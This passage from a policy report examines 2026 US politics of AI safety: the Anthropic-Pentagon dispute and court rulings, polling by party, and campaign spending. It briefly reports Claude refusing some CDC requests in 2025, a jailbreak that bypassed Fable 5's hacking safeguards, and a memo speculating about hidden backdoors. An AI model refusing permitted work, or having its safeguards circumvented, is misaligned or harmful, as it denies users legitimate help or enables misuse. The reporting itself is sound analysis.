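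Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump wrote that "Leftwing nut jobs" at Anthropic had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with a six-month phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling" and of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement about doing the most good, and many of its followers worry about catastrophic AI risk. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

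Neither man cited a biased answer from Claude or accused the company of censorship. Their main evidence that Anthropic was left-wing was its refusal to change the contract. That is weak evidence, because people in both parties distrust domestic surveillance, and Trump's Pentagon had signed the $200 million agreement while both restrictions were in force.

The response also went well beyond military work. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs were among the agencies that cut off or suspended Claude. A dispute over autonomous weapons gave the Pentagon a reason to change suppliers, but it hardly explains why Veterans Affairs had to do the same. Labeling the company progressive made a disagreement over two contract terms look like a reason to exclude it from the whole federal government.

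### What the courts decided

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. The law in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael had written in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The company produced unrebutted evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind.

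The remaining argument was that officials could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what Michael called its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. She relied in part on *NRA v. Vullo*, the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on official pressure. As further evidence of retaliation, she cited Michael's March 4 email to Amodei, sent after the designation, saying "we are very close here" on a contract.

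Lin also considered other evidence that Claude was unreliable for government work. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, but Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

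The federal appeals court in Washington ruled differently on September 25 under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It found, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, and rejected the company's free speech claim, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Republican presidents had appointed all three judges.

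Lin's ruling remained in effect, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain but could not rely on the wider measures she had struck down. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The majority's reasoning resembles that of Anthropic's more careful critics. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argued that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses. This argument would apply equally to a conservative company with the same terms, so it does not support the charge that Anthropic is progressive.

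Some of the groups most worried about censorship supported Anthropic in court. Lukianoff's group, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, filed a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) with the Cato Institute, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress, a centre-left industry group. The American Civil Liberties Union, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology think tank, also filed briefs for the company in Washington.

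### The export control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. The administration's reason had nothing to do with political bias or military contracts. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it saw no other way to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

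Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) is the main source for the government's reasons, because the letter gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with hacking. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic said that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, and that holding them all to this standard would essentially halt new releases.

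Anthropic had an interest in describing the problem as small. It objected to the procedure and the evidence, while repeating its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by statute. It later restored Fable 5 with stronger safeguards.

The order reversed the two sides' positions in the argument about censorship. Republicans had warned that Biden's safety officials might become gatekeepers for AI models, though Biden's order gave them no power to block one. Trump's administration blocked public access to a model on security grounds without publishing its evidence. No published evidence shows that hostility to Anthropic's politics caused the decision. In April, officials had been discussing cooperation with the company on an earlier Mythos model. They also had a plausible reason to worry that hackers would use the blocked model.

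The episode also complicates the complaint that Anthropic wants rules to hurt its competitors, since Anthropic was the company that lost access to its customers. But the complaint returned in July, when critics accused Amodei of wanting to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Quartz (2026), he denied that protecting AI companies from competition had ever been his goal. Capital Brief quoted him asking for mandatory safety tests of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". The same rules could still affect open developers more, because a developer that gives its model away may have less revenue to pay for tests and cannot recall copies if a problem appears later. Amodei also wanted the government to act against distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs. This might slow Chinese developers, and it would also protect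 Anthropic's business.

### Criticism from safety advocates

Some of the harshest criticism of Anthropic in 2026 came from people who thought it was not careful enough. On November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

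The centre's evidence included Anthropic's own safety policy. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that in February 2026, the month of the confrontation with Hegseth, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. The company had argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. That may be true, but every developer can make the same argument, and the centre had warned in *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* that loosening commitments speeds up development, which encourages further loosening.

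The signatories also accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which sounds much like Sacks's complaint. But Sacks blamed the company for too much regulation, while the centre said it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Both could be partly right if the company supports rules it can easily meet and opposes stricter ones. Some signatories, including co-founders of xAI and the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, had commercial interests of their own.

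The signatories cross party lines. They include the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Joe Allen, a writer who has covered AI for Steve Bannon's populist *War Room* programme. Max Tegmark, who has called for a pause in AI development, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the movement to build AI as fast as possible.

Researchers concerned with social harms had a different objection. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic had always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on the harm that existing chatbots cause. Khlaaf would have had much less reason to object if the company's safety work were mainly a way to promote progressive social policy, as the "woke" label implies.

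## What Republican and Democratic voters want

Most Republican voters want more regulation of AI, even though Republican leaders have often described it as censorship or a burden on business. Support is usually higher among Democrats. The gap between the parties ranges from almost nothing to nearly 30 percentage points, and it tends to be widest when pollsters ask people to judge the government's record rather than a particular rule. Pollsters mostly ask about regulation in general, so their results are only indirect evidence of whether voters see it as censorship.

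### Support for regulation in both parties

In September 2026, 91% of American adults told Quinnipiac University that it was important for the country to establish AI guardrails, including 74% who called it very important. But "guardrails" is a vague and appealing word that could mean anything from voluntary tests to licences. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Even if all of that 9% were Republicans, most Republicans would not have opposed the requirement.

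In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 adults, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

In June and July 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and also let them answer that the government had done too much. Only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats chose that answer, while 58% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats thought the government had done too little. If many Republican voters saw AI regulation as a threat to their freedom, more of them would probably have answered "too much". However, Trump had repealed Biden's order by then, so some Republicans who disliked the order may have thought the problem was over.

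In February 2026, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 2,509 adults nationally and found that 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favoured a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce regulations. Its *Common Ground 2026*, published that July, adds surveys of 19,564 adults in competitive states and congressional districts, where Republican support for the agency ranged from 66% to 85%.

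The Maryland figures may overstate how settled these opinions are. The programme recruited people from online panels that anyone can join, whereas Quinnipiac called random telephone numbers. Almost everyone in the Maryland survey also chose a side. The national share who gave no answer on one proposal rounds to 0% (Program for Public Consultation, 2026), while 13% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion on whether the government was doing enough.

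A survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, published in September 2025, found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Public Citizen (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, reported these figures in a memo.

Advocates have also commissioned polls. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a Democratic-aligned polling project, found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation in October 2026. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to Miami Herald's *How do Democrats,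 Republicans feel about AI?* Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* reports that 79% of 1,700 voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, a result the group used against a bill from Cruz. These groups choose which questions to ask and which results to publicise, but the Republican support they report is no higher than in the independent polls.

A Vanderbilt University survey found in March 2026 that more Republicans (61%) than Democrats (56%) favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026).

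| Survey | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 88% | 59% | 29 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | There should be more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 |
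| AI Policy Institute, in the Miami Herald, June 2026 | The government should review the most advanced models before release | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Gallup, in a memo by Public Citizen, September 2025 | Safety rules are worth slower development | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | A federal agency should regulate AI | 85% | 79% | 6 |
| Vanderbilt, in Axios, March 2026 | AI should be regulated | 56% | 61% | 5, with Republicans higher |

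The two widest gaps come from questions about what the government has done, which in 2026 were partly questions about Trump. A Democrat who dislikes him has a reason to say the government is doing too little, and a loyal Republican has a reason to defend it. Both have less reason to answer that way when asked about a proposal on its own. The surveys also used different samples, so small differences between the rows mean little.

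### Which party worries more

Pew had found since 2021 that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, as quoted in IP CloseUp's *GOP and Dem Voters are Equally Concerned About A.I* (2026). By June 2025 the difference had disappeared. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt more concerned than excited, in a survey of 5,023 adults.

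On other measures, Democrats were more worried than Republicans in 2026. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, though the gap shrinks to 11 points when people who were somewhat concerned are included. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September and found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed that AI is developing too fast (Labow, 2026). Democrats therefore seem to have overtaken Republicans in worry about AI after Trump returned to office, although these questions differ from Pew's and cannot show exactly when the change happened.

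Democrats may have turned against AI companies in reaction to Trump's close relations with the industry. In the Axios Harris rankings of corporate reputations, supporters of the two parties had similar views of AI companies in 2024. Two years later, Democrats had become much more negative and Republicans more positive, according to The Washington Times (2026), which linked the change to the new administration's support for AI.

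Fears about jobs and the environment are another possible explanation. In the Annenberg survey, 58% of Democrats but only 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) found in an October survey of 5,273 people that a rise in environmental concerns came mainly from young adults. These worries could have grown under a president of either party.

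Voters also differ over whom they trust to regulate AI. Tech Brew (2025) reported Pew's finding that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to do it effectively. About a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Pew asked the question in the spring of 2025, soon after Trump took office, so the answers probably reflect who was in power as well as views on regulation.

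### A gap over policy that predates the censorship charge

Democrats favored regulation more than Republicans did, even when Republicans were more worried. The clearest early evidence comes from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16.

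Officials from the two parties had similar expectations of most risks and benefits of AI, but they disagreed about policy. Democrats were more supportive of rules to make AI systems safe and fair, and of higher corporate taxes, stronger antitrust rules and a larger social safety net as responses to AI. This looks like the parties' usual disagreement about the role of government. Hatz and colleagues finished their second survey in June 2023, four months before Biden signed his order, so neither the order nor the campaign against it can explain the gap.

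In 2026, the public was also less divided by party over AI's harms than over the government's response. In the Annenberg survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country. That gap was 5 points, compared with 22 points on whether the government had done too little. In Quinnipiac's March survey, the gap was 7 points on whether AI would do more harm than good in daily life and 29 points on regulation. Opinions of Trump probably account for part of the larger gaps, but they could not have affected the local officials' answers in 2022 and 2023 in the same way.

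The available trends show no sign that Republican voters' support for AI regulation fell after the party adopted the censorship charge in 2024, as it should have if the charge had turned them against regulation. An earlier survey reported by The Fulcrum found that 68% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favoured a federal AI agency. In 2026, the Maryland researchers found 79% and 85%. The comparison is rough because the Maryland researchers have changed how they present proposals. According to CISSM, a Maryland research centre, they gave people in a 2025 survey on autonomous weapons, for example, a briefing and the best arguments on each side before asking for a decision.

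The Annenberg centre asked the same question twice in 2026. Between its first survey, in February and March, and its second, in June and July, the share who thought the government had done too little rose from 53% to 58% among Republicans and from 77% to 80% among Democrats. The gap narrowed from 24 points to 22. To judge whether that matters, one can estimate the standard error of the second gap from the numbers of Democrats (643) and Republicans (515). The factor of 1.67 allows for the extra uncertainty that weighting adds:

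√(1.67 × (0.80 × 0.20 / 643 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 515)) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points

The true gap between the parties was probably between 15 and 29 points (95% interval). The parties clearly differed, but a change of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

### Catastrophic risk, bias and misinformation

Republican politicians have objected most to the parts of AI safety policy that deal with bias and misinformation. If their voters agreed, they should support tests of dangerous capabilities much more than tests of bias. The polls do not show such a clear division, partly because pollsters often combine the two subjects.

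The Maryland researchers asked about a government-designed test for AI programs that make important decisions, such as whether to hire someone or approve a loan. They described its aim as ensuring that programs follow regulations, protect data and "do not have unintended biases". The test had the support of 78% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats. The same percentages supported an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI, a proposal that has more to do with catastrophic risk.

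So mentioning bias did not put many Republicans off. But the question also mentioned privacy and security, and it concerned decisions about people rather than a chatbot's opinions. "Unintended biases" could also appeal to a conservative who thinks AI is biased against conservatives. Respondents to the more explicit Program for Public Consultation (2025) questionnaire read that some programs had treated groups in a biased way, "e.g. by race or gender".

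Local officials seemed to care less about bias when a question asked about it alone. Of the officials Hatz and colleagues surveyed, 72% supported rules to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair", but only 52% supported audits of hiring systems for bias. An audit is also a more specific demand, which may explain some of the difference.

Voters in both parties accept some rules against false content. When Quinnipiac asked about AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements, 45% of Democrats wanted a ban and 41% wanted disclosure, compared with 32% and 51% of Republicans. Only 12% in each party opposed any regulation. In the Maryland survey, 89% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats would require labels on deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, video or audio. These rules cover speech, including political speech, which the First Amendment strongly protects. But investigators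 can often establish that a video is fabricated, so a voter may want it labeled and still object to officials deciding which claims about vaccines are misinformation.

The Republican remedy for biased models seems less popular. Around August 2025, soon after Trump's order on "woke AI", YouGov asked whether the government should refuse contracts to AI developers if their models advance DEI or any other aim it "considers ideologically biased". YouGov's *Policy Support* reports 29% in favour, 46% opposed and 25% unsure. Opponents may have liked diversity programmes or disliked letting the government decide what counts as bias.

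Support for oversight of dangerous models is much higher. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80% would let federal officials block a risky one. Compared with YouGov's results, this suggests that the public prefers rules about danger to rules about ideology, though the two surveys used different samples and wording.

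Jungherr and Rauchfleisch compared several aims within one study. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans about four reasons for adjusting a model's output:

- making it accurate and reliable
- making it safe, for example by withholding instructions for weapons or protecting privacy
- reducing bias
- presenting society as it ought to be, for example as more inclusive than it is

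They expected Republicans to oppose adjustments that reduce bias or promote inclusion as ideological, but to be more accepting of safety adjustments, since conservatives value security and protection. They expected Democrats to be more supportive of reducing bias and promoting inclusion, and people who strongly support free speech to be more critical of both.

In both the United States and Germany, accuracy and safety had more support than reducing bias and promoting an ideal society. Americans supported all four aims more than Germans did. Attitudes to free speech explained more of the variation in Germany than in the United States, where opinions were more uniform. Political ideology had more influence in the United States when the aim was to promote an ideal society. These results fit the expectation that Americans separate safety from social goals, but they do not show that free speech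 concerns were the main reason. The survey also did not test how people react when a politician calls one of these aims censorship.

### Competition with China

Competition with China may divide voters more than censorship does. In a Politico poll from September 2026, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow development and risk falling behind. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise the US lead. Labow likewise found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI, but differed more over competition with other countries.

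The effect of mentioning China depends on the wording. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). In March 2026, the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk, limited regulation or strict regulation that might let China take the lead. Of those voters, 43% chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict regulation, and the rest were unsure. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to choose limited regulation (48% to 42%), so Republican voters evidently do not always put the race with China first.

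### Party cues and the censorship label

A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which supporters may follow when forming an opinion. Polls alone cannot measure a cue's effect. If 59% of Republicans think the government is doing too little, the figure might have been 70%, or still 59%, if no politician had ever called AI safety censorship.

Experiments on other subjects show that party cues can strongly influence people's policy views. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students a generous or a strict welfare programme and told some of them which party supported it. Those students mostly followed their party, even when the programme conflicted with their usual views. In 2011, the political scientist John Bullock found that detailed information about a health policy affected partisans' opinions at least as much as party cues did.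 James Druckman and colleagues found in 2013 that people relied more on party endorsements, and less on the strength of arguments, when they learned that the parties were far apart.

These experiments suggest that the censorship label would affect Republicans most if their leaders used it consistently and gave little detail about the policy. Many voters might be open to being influenced in this way. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 63% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats said they knew just some or hardly anything about AI. In the winter Annenberg survey, a third of adults were unsure whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation.

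But Republican politicians disagree about AI, so the signal has been mixed. Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI either. In the September Associated Press survey, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, quoted by the Miami Herald (2026), saw "real potential rewards" for whichever party could persuade the public that it had the right approach.

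Broad support may not put much pressure on politicians if voters care more about other issues. Navigator found that AI ranked below inflation and the economy, though people increasingly wanted the president and Congress to make it a priority. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but they would not necessarily change their vote over it.

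Researchers could test the effect of the censorship label directly by describing the same policy to everyone, such as mandatory tests of whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. They would randomly tell some people that Republican leaders call the policy censorship, tell others only that Republican leaders oppose it, and tell a third group neither. Comparing the three groups would separate the effect of the word "censorship" from that of party loyalty. Another version of the experiment could replace "safety" with "security".

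To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in Republican support from 75% to 70%, such an experiment would need about 1,250 Republicans for each version, more than twice as many as took part in the whole Annenberg survey.

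## Divisions over AI safety within each party

Party cues on AI are mixed because politicians in the same party disagree about what the main danger is. Some Republicans are most afraid of losing to China, while others worry more about federal officials or technology companies. Democrats mostly agree that the government should act, but they disagree about which harms to address first and whether AI development should continue at all. The groups overlap, and Vance, for example, usually argues for developing AI quickly but has also worried that AI companions will replace human relationships.

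### Republicans who put speed first

Trump and his closest allies on AI mainly fear that regulation would let China take the lead. The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation* quotes Vance asking in May 2025 whether China would pause if America did, and warning that Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI" (PRC is the People's Republic of China). This is a strong argument against the United States pausing AI development alone, but a much weaker one against safety tests like AISI's, which blocked no releases.

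By September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were calling for slower development. Trump dismissed the latest safety warnings as the work of "negative forces", according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). Sacks, who was no longer Trump's AI adviser, replied that companies could slow down without using Washington to hold back their competitors. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed and rejected an emergency moratorium. But Vance's reasoning about China applies to companies too, as Anthropic had argued when it dropped its commitments to pause.

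These Republicans will accept voluntary cooperation. Johnson wanted a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give the government early access to their most advanced models for national security reviews. Many in this group would also accept a federal law if it replaced state laws. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation* reports that Building America's Future, a pro-Trump group that Musk has funded, paid for advertisements asking Congress for such a law.

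### Republicans who distrust the government

Cruz also worries about China, but his fear of censorship led his committee to ask for limits on CAISI before any new regulation. He led the Senate campaign for a moratorium on state AI laws, and after it failed, he told reporters that the moratorium would "absolutely" come back.

Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky has been at least as suspicious of federal officials. His Free Speech Protection Act, introduced in 2023, would have penalised federal employees who used their positions to suppress lawful speech. Yet Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* lists Paul among the Republicans who rebelled over the moratorium. People who want less government could take either side, because a moratorium removes rules by letting Congress overrule the states. Seventeen Republican governors objected to Congress overruling the states, as did Representative Marjorie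 Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for the bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium.

### Populists and social conservatives

Another group of Republicans mainly distrusts AI companies. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri told *The Dispatch* that if AI enthusiasts were right, the change would be as large as the Industrial Revolution, and asked whether America would still have accountants, lawyers or factory workers. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and former school counsellor, told Woolf that companies should not test their products on children. Joe Allen, the *War Room* writer, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind one of "the most blasphemous endeavors".

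Allen's objection leads some religious conservatives to support AI safety in the narrow sense, though for an unusual reason. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God gave humans a special place on Earth and that nothing should supersede them. Someone who believes this can oppose superintelligence without accepting any forecast about when it will arrive or how it might escape control.

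Populists would accept more regulation than other Republicans. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter from Humans First, a conservative group, asking the White House to require a government review of the most powerful models before release, whereas Biden's order had required only reports. In March 2026, social conservatives formed the Alliance for a Better Future, a coalition for tougher AI rules. According to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026), the coalition's members included the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies, and it planned to spend at least $10 million that year.

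### One grievance, two conclusions

Many populists also believe that technology companies censored conservatives, and some lost accounts themselves. YouTube removed Bannon's channel in January 2021, and Twitter banned Greene's personal account a year later over posts about COVID-19. Cruz and Jordan emphasise the role of officials who pressured the platforms, and conclude that the government should have less power over AI. Populists blame the companies more and want the government to restrain them. The First Amendment does not bind private companies, so a conservative with a complaint against Google needs a new law.

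Hawley has followed this reasoning for years. In 2019 he proposed that large platforms should have to show the FTC that they moderated content neutrally to keep their Section 230 protection from lawsuits. In 2023 he and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny AI companies that protection for what their models generate. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee made the connection explicit in 2025 when she abandoned a compromise with Cruz on the moratorium, saying the provision could let "Big Tech" continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1 shortly afterward.

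In December 2025 Sacks used the same grievance to argue for preemption, saying that the main threat of AI censorship came from Democratic-run states and that only federal action could stop them. Supporters and opponents of preemption could therefore both tell conservative voters that they were fighting censorship.

The populist argument supports some rules better than others. A law that made developers keep their models politically neutral would probably face the same First Amendment objections as the FTC's draft. A right to sue over a chatbot that encouraged a child's suicide raises fewer of these problems, and so does a test of whether a model helps with weapons. Censorship may also matter less to populists than Blackburn's phrase suggests. The conservatives Woolf interviewed talked mostly about children and religion. Past disputes over speech help explain why they distrust the companies'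 promises, but most of the rules they want concern other harms.

### Divisions among Democrats

Democrats who focus on civil rights fear that automated systems will unfairly deny people jobs, homes or loans. Representative Yvette Clarke of New York has repeatedly introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies assess such systems for bias and other harms. These Democrats believe that a law covering only bioweapons and rogue AI would fail to protect people whom AI is already hurting.

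Other Democrats put catastrophic risk first. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland has demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews, and Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota has worked with the Republican Senate leader, John Thune, on requirements to test for catastrophic risks and report them. A Democrat with these priorities can accept a bill without bias provisions as a first step.

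Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want more than testing. According to Basu, they want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violators. This goes further than almost any Republican has proposed, and it gives opponents of milder bills something easy to criticize.

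A fourth group is closer to the industry. Representative Ritchie Torres of New York was the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million in support from pro-AI groups, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Leading the Future, the largest industry-backed campaign group, also endorsed Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam. Some have local reasons to want AI companies to prosper. Liccardo represents part of Silicon Valley, and Subramanyam's district in Virginia has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres. But The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which urged all the endorsed Democrats to reject the endorsement, listed Clarke among them too, so an endorsement is weak evidence that a Democrat opposes regulation.

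### How bias provisions can cost votes

A sponsor who needs 60 votes in the Senate has to win support from several of these groups, and provisions against bias can divide them. Suppose 62 senators, 38 Democrats and 24 Republicans, support a bill to test whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. If the sponsor adds audits for discrimination, seven more Democrats support the bill, but 12 Republicans withdraw because they fear that officials will use the audits to influence models' answers or to demand equal results for different groups. The bill then has 57 votes, three too few to pass.

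A bill can also fail because it leaves the audits out. If a version with audits had the support of 45 Democrats and 16 Republicans, removing the audits might gain six Republicans and lose ten Democrats, which again leaves 57 votes. Democrats have more reason to oppose the bill if it also preempts state law. A narrow federal law gives civil rights advocates nothing new, and if it displaces a law like Colorado's, it also takes away something they have already won.

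The American Privacy Rights Act, which had sponsors from both parties, ran into this problem in June 2024. The bill would have barred companies from using personal data to discriminate and required large ones to assess their algorithms. The Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee removed those provisions to win over her party's leaders, and many civil rights groups then opposed the bill. The leaders still objected to other parts, including a right for individuals to sue, and the committee cancelled its markup. Because the leaders had several objections, the case does not prove that bias provisions alone can block a bill.

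### The two campaign networks

Two networks of super PACs tried to influence these arguments in the 2026 elections. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on a race if it does not coordinate with a candidate's campaign. Each network had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to campaign for light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Its founders hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a pro-cryptocurrency political network that in 2024 helped unseat a senator critical of the industry (Fortune, 2025).

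Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and campaign for stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress lead it, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson. By July 2026, Anthropic had given Public First's parent organisation, Public First Action, $40 million on the condition that none of it went towards influencing elections (Anthropic, 2026). That condition may matter less than it seems, because the group could use Anthropic's money for policy work and spend more of other donors' money on candidates. Amodei and other Anthropic employees also gave about $3.2 million directly to the network's super PACs, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

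In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed AI safeguards. Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reports that the project began with more than $7 million of advertising featuring Hawley, Senators Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, and Representative Byron Donalds. Stewart had already made a conservative case for safeguards in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), saying that they protect children, defend American workers and keep advanced technology away from China. He did not mention bias or misinformation. Leading the Future, on the opposing side, had also funded a group supporting Donalds, according to WYSU (2026).

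Public First's AI safety money has supported candidates from both parties. In Citation Needed's tally, which omits some of the autumn money, 67% of the network's spending supported Democrats and 28% supported Republicans. Most of the Democratic share went to supporting one candidate, Alex Bores. Excluding the $13.2 million spent on him, the network had spent about $2.4 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans.

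### Advertisements that rarely mentioned AI

Many of the advertisements avoided AI, the subject that had motivated the donors. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that Leading the Future's Republican arm had spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober, a Texas candidate for the House, a "MAGA warrior" and did not mention AI. Wieder's *'I got crushed'* reports that Public First's Republican arm quoted Trump's praise for Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. Both networks evidently thought that loyalty to Trump would persuade Republican primary voters better than arguments about AI policy.

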